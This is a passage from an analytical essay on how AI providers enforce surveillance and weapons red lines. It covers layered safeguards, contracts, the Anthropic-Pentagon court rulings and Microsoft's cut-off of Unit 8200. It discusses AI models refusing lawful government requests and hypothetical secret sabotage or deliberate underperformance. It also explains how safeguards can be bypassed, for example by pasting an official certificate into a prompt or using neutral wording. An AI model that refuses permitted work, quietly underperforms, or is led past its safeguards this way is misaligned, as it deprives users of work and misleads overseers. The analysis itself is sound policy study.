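Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause disables all three, and that they fail independently in the other 95%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The combined failure rate is about 50 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the common cause, so improving the layers or adding more of them barely reduces it.

| Change | Forbidden projects that get through |
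|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Each layer misses 1% instead of 10% | 5.0% |
| A fourth layer that also misses 10% | 5.0% |
| The common cause occurs in 2.5% of cases instead of 5% | 2.6% |

An official authorisation could be such a cause. If a department lawyer certifies the population-wide project as lawful, the analyst can paste the certificate into the prompt and the model may comply. The classifier may exempt approved programmes, and the reviewer may close the alert after finding a signature. Moving the work to a sealed network would also disable every control the provider operates, though a refusal trained into the weights would remain if nobody fine-tuned the model.

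Layers can also fail together when the same projects are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose a tenth of forbidden projects use neutral wording, and each layer misses 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% on average, so testing each layer separately would give the same result as before. But together the three layers now miss about 5.5% (0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³), even though all of them are running.

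The definition of surveillance is the shared cause of failure that is easiest to overlook. A provider will probably use one written definition to train the refusals, build the classifier and instruct the reviewers. If that definition leaves out purchased data, all three layers will let the population-wide project through every time.

Layers help most when they rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. But the probe and the classifier learned from the same written rules, so a gap in the rules would affect both. A limit on how many people's files a customer may process doesn't depend on those rules or on how a request is worded, so it complements a classifier better than a second classifier would.

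Every additional layer that can block requests adds false refusals. Three layers that each wrongly block a different 1% of permitted requests would together block about 3%, unless the provider has some of them flag requests instead of blocking them.

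## What contracts and licences can enforce

A customer that accepts a usage policy must not use the model in the ways it prohibits, and the provider has grounds to end the agreement if the customer does so anyway. The policy also records what the two sides agreed, which an employee, a journalist or a judge can later cite against either of them. But the policy alone doesn't prevent a prohibited use. If the analyst in the records example schedules the nationwide ranking for tonight, it will run even if the contract forbids it.

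The public record of military AI contracts is incomplete. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The outlet had to sue to get them, and the government had blacked out large parts. Biddle reports that, in the dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" clause, the government's lawyer eventually said the released document wasn't the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date.

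### When a ban deters a breach

A contract can prevent a breach only by influencing the customer's decision beforehand. A customer that simply weighs gains against losses will keep to the contract if:

d × S > b

Here d is the chance that the provider detects the breach, S is the customer's loss if sanctioned, and b is the customer's gain from the breach. If S is 100 and b is 10, d must exceed 10% for the sanction to deter the breach.

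This works only if detection leads to action. If the provider has a 30% chance of learning the facts, a 50% chance of then concluding that the customer broke the contract, and a 50% chance of acting on that conclusion, the effective value of d is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. At that level the customer gains from the breach, even though the provider learns of 30% of such cases.

The sanction, S, depends on what else the customer can buy. S might be 100 if no other model works on the customer's network, but only 20 if a competitor can take over within weeks. When S is 20, the probability of detection, d, would have to exceed 50% to deter the customer. If S is 10 or less, even certain detection isn't enough. According to thezvi, Claude Gov was the only model running on the department's classified networks when the dispute broke out, because OpenAI's and xAI's models weren't ready, although both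 companies had signed contracts. So S was probably high for a few months, and would have fallen as the competitors' models arrived.

The formula also treats the customer as one person. An officer who wants a result this week may not care that the department could lose a supplier next year. But many officials keep to a contract because their employer signed it. A department lawyer who finds that a clause forbids a new programme has a reason to say no, even if no outsider would ever hear of it. This may be the main way a usage policy works in a large bureaucracy, though it depends on clear wording and on officials who accept that the supplier may set such a limit.

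### Claude Gov

The department's use of Claude tests what a contract can enforce nearly on its own, because Anthropic had almost no other way to enforce the surveillance ban. According to an August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and these partners accepted the usage policy for the department's work. Anthropic only delivers the model, either to the department or to a main contractor.

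After that, Anthropic can't see the prompts or their risk scores, and it can't alter or shut down the model. The court's phrase "a purely contractual limit" therefore accurately described the surveillance ban.

Some accounts gave Anthropic more control than this. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote in March that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The blogger thezvi listed several protections around the original deployment but didn't know how many were in the contract. The court record is better evidence. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, which the government didn't rebut, and the government later backed away from the claim. Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch". Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it lacked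 access, since it could hardly sabotage a model that it couldn't reach, but the same lack of access meant that it couldn't enforce its red line.

Anthropic could still have learned of a breach from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. But it seems to have known little about ordinary military use. Lawfare cites a report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed children at an Iranian school, he did not know.

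Asking questions carried a risk too. An Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't show whether the question concerned the model's abilities, the law or morality. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode in the memorandum that justified the supply-chain designation. A supplier that expects this reaction will probably ask less often, which lowers d further.

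The department still spent three months trying to remove a ban that Anthropic couldn't enforce. It may have objected on principle to a company limiting lawful work, feared embarrassment if a breach leaked, or had lawyers who took the clause seriously. No breach of the surveillance ban has come to light, but with so little visibility, that is weak evidence that none happened.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

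Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company has acted on that ban against Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls since 2022 in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system reportedly took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and intelligence sources said officers used them to prepare air strikes. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit.

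Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), first published in May, reported that an internal and an external review, based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. The company added that it couldn't see how customers use its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's story, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a further review.

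Nobody in either investigation listened to the calls. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't open customers' content in such an investigation. The investigators instead used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account by showing that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled the services concerned and thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access".

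Smith's statement doesn't say outright that the unit breached the terms, but sources quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the company privately accused it of doing so. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the rules. To act, Microsoft needed only control over the service and enough evidence to satisfy itself, not a judge's approval.

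### Why Microsoft could enforce its terms

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Mass surveillance of civilians | Mass surveillance of Americans |
| Where the system ran | Microsoft's own data centres | Systems that the government or its contractors run |
| What the provider could check | Storage, services used, its own emails | Almost nothing about the use |
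| Source of the tip | Journalists with leaked documents and inside sources | No known breach |
| Could the provider switch it off? | Yes | No |
| Customer's hold over the provider | A foreign ministry's business | The power to bar it from military work |

Microsoft would probably have kept to its May finding without the leak, even though the data was on its own machines, and if it hadn't hosted the data, it could only have sent a letter. Lawfare pointed out that the case shows a private company using a "kill switch", which Anthropic lacked, to limit a state's surveillance programme.

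Microsoft employees had also protested for months, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the servers' location in Europe exposed the company to strict privacy laws. Both pressures raised the chance, in the formula, that Microsoft would act on what it learned.

The sanction was weak. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, weeks before the cut-off, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this. Microsoft's decision therefore ended its own part in the programme after about three years, but the programme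 probably continued.

Microsoft's enforcement had consequences for both sides. By May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers in its governance department had left, following an investigation into whether the branch had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work. Israeli defence units had moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google. According to Globes, those companies' agreements with Israel are believed to make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, the units' new suppliers have largely given up the right to enforce a red line as Microsoft did.

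Microsoft has also tried to make future cases easier to detect. It is tightening its review of national security deals before signing, and employees can now anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. It is also examining how it manages foreign security clearances. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a customer is doing but not be free to tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared engineers could be in the same position.

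### The clauses OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's position is closer to Microsoft's, because it runs its models for the department as a cloud service. OpenAI has said that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, as with any contract, but that it didn't expect this to happen. The clauses it has published don't specify who decides whether a violation has occurred, how much notice OpenAI must give, or whether the service continues during a dispute.

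The rest of the contract may deal with some of this. The Intercept found that an amendment dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government had redacted the whole section. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section. This doesn't prove that those companies have weaker terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

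The same amendment allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, to help staff use the system. An engineer who works alongside the analysts could learn what a project is for in a way that a classifier can't. But the engineer is there to make the system work, and is bound by the same secrecy rules as OpenAI's other cleared staff.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, thinks OpenAI's control over its cloud and safety systems could restrict the department more than the explicit bans Anthropic wanted (Tillipman, 2026). That seems right for work that has to keep going through OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI could stop it by cutting off access. Cutting off access would do little to stop an agency from running a ranking program elsewhere once the model has finished writing it.

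OpenAI also relies on a frozen-law clause, which ties the limits to the law as it stood when the parties signed. The published wording supports that reading better for weapons than for surveillance. The weapons clause cites a Defense Department directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The surveillance clauses cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Those years identify the statutes but hardly fix the version in force in February 2026, because Congress has amended both many times. The clauses also refer to "applicable" law, which usually means whatever law applies at the time of the conduct.

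Even if the frozen-law clause worked perfectly, it would preserve the current law's gap for purchased location data. OpenAI's March amendment does more to address that gap because it explicitly mentions such data.

Even if a contract freezes the text of a law, the government can still reinterpret it. The government's bulk collection of phone records rested on a broad reading of the word "relevant" in a surveillance statute, and most of the public learned of that reading only years later. To prevent this, a company would have to write its own interpretation into the contract, for example that buying the records of people who aren't suspects counts as surveillance.

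### When the government denies the breach

If OpenAI discovers the population-wide records project and calls it a breach, the department's lawyers might reply that the work is lawful and the clause doesn't cover it. OpenAI can then complain, withhold the service, terminate the contract or sue.

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's options depend on how the government bought the system, the type of contract and its terms. In an ordinary federal procurement, a supplier first takes its claim to the government's contracting officer. It can then appeal to a special board or to the Court of Federal Claims, but a standard clause usually obliges it to keep working in the meantime. The $200 million deals of 2025 were prototype agreements, which fall outside many of these rules, so the supplier's options under them depend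 largely on the dispute terms the parties wrote themselves.

A lawsuit is also a poor way to stop surveillance. In contract cases against the federal government, courts mostly award money and rarely order an agency to do or stop something. OpenAI might struggle to show a financial loss, since the department would have paid for every request. The residents whose files the agency ranked were harmed, but they aren't parties to the contract. Most of the evidence would be classified.

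Stopping the service is quicker but riskier. If a court later agrees with the department, the company will have breached the contract. The government can also retaliate outside the contract, as it did against Anthropic over terms still under negotiation. Even if it doesn't retaliate, it can stop buying from the company. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and says the company has never challenged this.

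New procurement rules could weaken termination further. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* quotes draft federal rules under which an AI supplier must grant "an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for any lawful government purpose. A supplier might still be able to refuse to deliver a new model, but it couldn't withdraw permission to use one it had already delivered. It is less clear how this would work for a cloud service, which the supplier has to keep running.

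A provider could reduce the problem by agreeing on a dispute procedure with the department before signing. The contract might name an arbitrator who has a security clearance and whom both sides trust, and let the provider suspend one disputed project while other work continues. Suspending one project would disrupt the department less, which lowers S, but a provider would be much more likely to do that than to cut off a whole military.

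### Licences for open-weight models

Providers of open-weight models use licences to try to restrict what people they have never met do with the models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Llama's licence terms prohibited military use and espionage. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it by closing an account or switching off a server.

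In this case d was almost 1, because the researchers had described the tool in a published paper. But S was close to zero, because a foreign army can ignore what typically follows a breach of such a licence, which is that the licence ends and the user must delete the model. The Chinese protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI exposed in 2025 also relied mostly on Llama. Meta doesn't seem to have taken legal action in either case.

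The legal basis is uncertain as well. A licence usually works because copying the work without permission would infringe copyright. US copyright protects what people create, and it is doubtful whether it covers model weights, which are numbers that a training program calculated. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract with those who accepted it, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have done so.

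A valid copyright would add little against the US government, because federal law allows an owner to claim money for unauthorised government use but not to get a court order stopping it. Licences have more effect on companies with assets in the United States or Europe. A defence contractor's lawyers will probably object to building a product on a model whose licence forbids that use, because a customer or competitor could find out and the contractor could lose the product.

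The owner can also make exceptions without changing the weights. A few days after the ChatBIT report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

### What contracts do better

Contract terms can depend on facts that a model or classifier can't check. For example, a clause can allow an analyst to match phone records to named people only under a court order. The model receives only a claim that the order exists, but an auditor can ask to see it. A clause can also cite a particular statute, cover work that the customer does without the model, and define surveillance by its purpose.

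Exceptions are also easier to handle under a contract than through model training. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages, beyond its normal commercial terms. It approved some requests and denied others. Training a model to make the same distinctions would have taken far longer than the emergency allowed, and the model would have lacked most of the facts.

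The parties can also correct a contract quickly. OpenAI and the department rewrote their surveillance clause within three days of the first public criticism, whereas changing a trained refusal in Claude Gov would take a new model and a new round of testing. But a contract that is easy to change also helps a customer that wants a ban removed. The dispute with Anthropic began because the department wanted this.

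Finally, a court can check a disputed claim against a contract's written terms. Michael had accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin could compare that accusation with the usage policy and months of emails, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond the policy. Inspecting model weights could not have settled the question. But that case was about how the government had treated Anthropic, and no court has yet decided whether a government customer crossed an AI company's red line.

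A contract can also require the customer to produce the evidence the provider needs. For example, every three months an official could sign a count of the people in the United States whom the system had helped to profile, and an auditor with a security clearance could check it against the logs. The count would be 40 for the port investigation and about 260 million for the population-wide project, so the provider could tell them apart without reading a prompt. The department would have to agree to this. Officials running a secret programme could leave it out of the count, but they would need somebody willing to sign a false figure.

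## Who has the right to set and enforce a red line

The two sides of the Anthropic dispute agree more about a provider's right to set red lines than their public statements suggest. In the March ruling, *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, accepts that the department may drop Claude and look for a supplier that allows all lawful uses. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The two sides disagree about whether a company may keep supplying its model while forbidding some lawful uses, and about what the government may do to a company that does.

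### The case against a private veto

The argument against private red lines has four steps.

1. In a democracy, elected officials decide how the state uses force and surveillance, within laws that courts interpret.
2. Some of the uses that a company forbids are lawful.
3. If the company trains its model to refuse them, the refusal takes effect wherever the model runs, and nobody outside the company can appeal against it.
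4. The company has then made a decision that belongs to people whom voters can remove.

Joel Thayer of AFPI says that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view of who weighs the dangers of AI in war, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic accepts much of this. In refusing the Department of War's terms, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

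One reply is that a seller may decline to sell. Officials may have the right to decide what the state does without having a right to any particular person's help. A translator can turn down work on an interrogation even if the interrogation is lawful. When Congress wants to compel a supplier, it can pass a statute such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use.

Thayer's answer depends on when the company refuses. The government can plan for a refusal made before the sale, but a refusal in the middle of an operation may leave soldiers without a tool they were counting on. This is a good objection to a supplier that adds restrictions later. It doesn't apply well to Anthropic's contract, because the two bans had always been in the terms for military work, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. It applies better to trained refusals, since a customer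 may first run into one during an operation.

Anthropic replied that the law lags behind the technology. An agency can legally buy the whole population's location records partly because reading them all was too expensive when legislators last considered the subject, so the purchase being lawful doesn't mean that elected representatives approved of it. But almost every supplier thinks the law is behind on something. A company whose owners dislike gun control could refuse to help trace firearms on the grounds that Congress hadn't foreseen tracing by AI.

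Withholding a new tool usually leaves officials with the powers they had before, which strengthens the case for a company's red line. This becomes less true as agencies come to depend on AI for ordinary work. The argument that the law lags behind the technology supports only a provisional red line. If Congress debated population-wide profiling and expressly allowed it, the law would no longer be lagging, and Anthropic would have to rely on its right not to sell.

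The customer may also buy elsewhere. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer, whom Constantin cites. A veto that the government can escape in seven months is weak. Unfortunately, a company's red line is easiest to justify when the government can switch suppliers, which is also when the line has the least effect. If every company with a leading model adopted the same ban, the department would be left with older open-weight models, and a handful of executives would in effect have set national policy. Congress could still compel one of the companies to supply a model, or fund a new one, but that would take time.

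### The many hands argument

Claude's constitution contains an opposing argument. Anthropic uses it to justify the hard constraint against helping anyone seize illegitimate power, but the argument also applies to mass repression.

1. People who seized power illegitimately, or kept it by repression, have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and clerks.
2. Those people could refuse, and an attempt could fail if enough of them did.
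3. AI could do much of their work, so a ruler would need far fewer willing people.
4. A model that refuses can restore some of the lost check.

Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse even if Anthropic gives the order.

East Germany offers evidence both for and against the historical claim. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the government fell within weeks. But the Stasi, the country's secret police, had by then found willing staff for four decades. By the end it had about 90,000 full-time employees and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Conscience seems to have stopped very little of the routine surveillance. The need for so many people was a more reliable limit, because people cost money and some of them reveal what they know.

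AI removes that limit for desk work. As calculated earlier, a few thousand copies of a model could read a long file on every American adult within a year. The same job would take hundreds of thousands of human analysts, and no agency could hire that many secretly. Arrests and prisons still need people, so the claim that AI can replace the people a police state relies on is much stronger for surveillance than for the rest of its work.

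It's less clear that a model's refusal can stand in for a person's. Suppose 100 clerks work on a population-wide ranking, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

Now suppose that 100 copies of one model do the work, and there is a 5% chance that training has taught the model to refuse this kind of project. Either every copy refuses or none does. The average number of refusals is still five, as it was with the clerks, but there is a 95% chance that no copy objects, whereas at least one clerk almost certainly would. In practice, a model's answers vary with the wording and sometimes by chance, but this gives little protection because the analyst can simply ask another copy. A clerk who refuses, by contrast, remembers the request and may mention it to a colleague or a journalist.

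Uniformity also has an advantage. If the provider gets the training right, every copy refuses, and nobody can pressure the copies with threats to their families or offers of promotion. But a training mistake would affect every copy, and could stop a lawful investigation across a whole agency.

A soldier who refuses an order is accountable for the refusal. A court martial may examine whether the order was lawful, and the prospect of a trial discourages frivolous refusals. A model faces no penalty for refusing, and its developer decided what it would refuse months earlier, in general terms, without knowing the case. American soldiers also have a duty to disobey only clearly unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic's red lines cover lawful ones too. A closer comparison might be an official who resigns over a lawful programme that they find repugnant. The work stops until the agency finds a replacement,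 much as a customer's work stops when it has to change suppliers.

The argument supports refusing to help with a coup better than it supports banning surveillance by an elected government. Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone gained power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. A programme that a normal administration runs under existing law would mostly pass these tests, unless officials hid it from the courts. There is still an indirect case for refusing, because an administration with modest aims could build the nightly ranking and leave it to a successor with worse aims, who could use it without anyone having to agree again.

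A trained refusal doesn't return the check to the public either. It moves the check from thousands of employees to a few companies, and whoever controls the training can remove it. The companies' engineers may then matter most, because a government that wants to strip a model's refusals needs them or somebody with their skills. Some of them have already taken a position. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities.

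### Disclosed and hidden restrictions

Whatever one thinks of private red lines, a provider that sets one deceives its customer only if it hides it. A commander who reads in a contract that Claude may not run autonomous weapons can plan around the ban or buy a different model, but it is too late for that if the commander learns of the restriction when the model declines a request in the middle of an operation. It would be worse if the model accepted the job and deliberately did it badly. Anthropic stated its two red lines in the contract, in months of emails and eventually in the newspapers.

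A provider can't disclose everything its model will refuse, because it doesn't know. It can publish the rules it wrote, but the finished model may apply them to requests nobody had in mind, as the CDC found. The customer's own tests will catch common refusals but miss rare ones. Even an honest provider therefore can't prove that the weights contain only the restrictions on its list.

Government lawyers used this uncertainty. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, they argued before Judge Lin that trust had broken down during the negotiations and that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations. Lin wondered why "someone questioning the way things work would lead to suspicion" of a kill switch.

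The department can reasonably ask whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model, because it can't fully inspect any leading model. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the department's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The special worry about Anthropic came from the public quarrel. A company that planned secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause and say nothing, whereas Anthropic objected openly and risked losing its agreement with the department. The quarrel therefore seems to be weak evidence against sabotage, though it doesn't rule it out, since strong convictions could still tempt somebody at the company to go further than its official position.

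A model can reduce the problem by disclosing every refusal. The customer then learns of the restriction at the first refusal and can complain or take the work elsewhere. The provider could also list what it changed in each new version and share its test results. The department would still have to trust that list, as it has to trust every other supplier's list.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin's 27 August order in the Northern District rests largely on how little evidence the government produced. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, but the court found it undisputed that the company can't.

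The government also didn't act as though it feared sabotage. Before the dispute, the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both usage restrictions already in place. A few days before the designation, Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract with the company, and by August officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

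Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the administration, and that this was retaliation against speech protected by the First Amendment. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing the company without a prior hearing, and had gone beyond Section 3252, the procurement statute it relied on in that case. That law concerns the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

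The order protects a company's freedom to state its terms and criticise the government without suffering a penalty far larger than a lost contract. It doesn't give AI companies a right to impose red lines on the government. Lin repeated that the department is free to choose its supplier, and had written in March that the policy question behind the dispute was not for the court to answer.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

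The second designation rested on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act's definition of a supply-chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" such things as its design, distribution, operation or maintenance, so as to spy through the product or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use. The definition doesn't include the word "adversary", and the outcome depended largely on what "manipulate" means.

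Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, gave the word a dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains this reading in detail. CCIA, a technology trade association, was among the groups that filed a brief for Anthropic and strongly disagrees with the result.

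The majority did not doubt that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later parts of the opinion.

The D.C. Circuit then relied on three facts. First, Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, the best-known case being the CDC's. Third, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny explains that press reports in the record linked this dispute to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president,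 Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic's lack of a kill switch had mattered a great deal in California but made little difference here. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That's a fair point about technology that goes out of date within months, but the department tests each new version before approving it and could have kept the old one while it looked for another supplier.

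The statute allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the department's contractors could still have used Claude. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of it. It was also reluctant to second-guess the department on security. The same judges had declined to suspend the designation in April, after weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

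On free speech, the majority inferred from the order of events that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its advocacy, caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still signed an agreement with it in July 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only after Amodei's final refusal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

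This explains when the department acted, but not why it went so far, since a customer that can't agree on terms normally walks away. Hegseth's announcement also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", which suggests that he was reacting to more than a contract term. The majority dismissed this language because it seldom helps in judging whether an executive action is lawful, while Lin treated the government's words as important evidence.

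| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| No access to deployed models | Undercuts the government's case | Doesn't settle it, because Anthropic trains the next version |
| Cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice before the penalty | Required | Notice afterwards was enough, given the urgency |

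The two courts disagree about why the government acted and whether it had to hear Anthropic first, but they disagree less than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. In the statute, the word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lawyers often read a general word at the end of such a list as covering things similar to the others. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" refers to subversive acts by deceptive means, and that Congress had hostile actors in mind. On this reading, the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson didn't need to rule on free speech, having decided that the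 statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, uses the law's history to support this reading, arguing that Congress described different threats from the ones the majority drew from dictionary definitions. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Still, Henderson's interpretation seems more natural, since almost every supplier "skillfully arranges" how its product works, and software that locks out a user without a valid licence would also deny a function by design.

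Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its petition for a rehearing, claiming that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). This is slightly overstated because the Secretary must still make a written finding that the exclusion is necessary, though the majority's decision shows that it takes little to satisfy a court on that point.

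### The legal risk of restrictions in the weights

A trained refusal fits the majority's definition almost word for word, because the provider shapes the model's design through training and, as a result, the model declines to perform a function. A contract clause doesn't change the model's design, so if the department breaks the clause, the model still does the work, and the provider can complain or sue. A provider that wants to sell to the US government therefore seems to take on a legal risk if it trains a red line into the weights, and it might avoid that risk by putting the red line only in a contract.

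The opinion supports this conclusion only in part. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied to the department's work only through the contract, and the built-in restrictions that the majority described mainly concerned other subjects, such as biological weapons. The department had accepted those built-in restrictions for more than a year and acted only when the contract talks failed. So the contract dispute led to the designation, and the restrictions in the weights helped make it lawful. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the ruling doesn't require the department to exclude those companies.

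Contract terms are not clearly safe either. Henderson pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, a supplier poses a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions on an article's functioning". The statute covers manipulation of a product's design, distribution and maintenance. Withholding an update to enforce a usage policy might count as manipulating distribution or maintenance. A provider would be safest enforcing its contract only in court, though that is close to not enforcing it.

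Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum from June requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. A company might therefore need the customer's permission to add a new refusal to the next version of its model. If stricter filters count as degrading the model, the memorandum could also cause trouble for OpenAI, which says it runs and updates its own classifiers on the department's systems.

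All of this concerns sales to the federal government. A bank or a hospital can't designate its supplier a national security risk. The law may change again if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case.

### Governments without free elections

Most of the case against private red lines doesn't apply when the customer is a dictatorship. Its citizens can't remove the people who decide what is lawful, its courts may not be independent, and an "any lawful use" clause allows whatever the ruler decrees. A company that refuses to build a system for ranking dissidents there isn't overruling voters, because citizens had no say in the decision. The many hands argument is also strongest there, since few other checks remain.

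A company has a strong right to refuse in such a place, but it has less power there and often little chance of stopping the project. A government with its own engineers can use open-weight models, or domestic ones that refuse less. In Mali, Anthropic banned the account behind the surveillance platform, but the platform could carry on without Claude. If the company has staff in the country, the government may also threaten them.

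It is also hard to say which governments belong in this group. Many hold elections but control the press, or win fairly and then weaken the courts. If a provider applied its red lines only to governments it considered illegitimate, it would have to judge each government customer publicly, and it would probably be slowest to call its largest customer illegitimate. A rule that applies to every government avoids this, but it also denies democratic governments some lawful uses, as the department complained.

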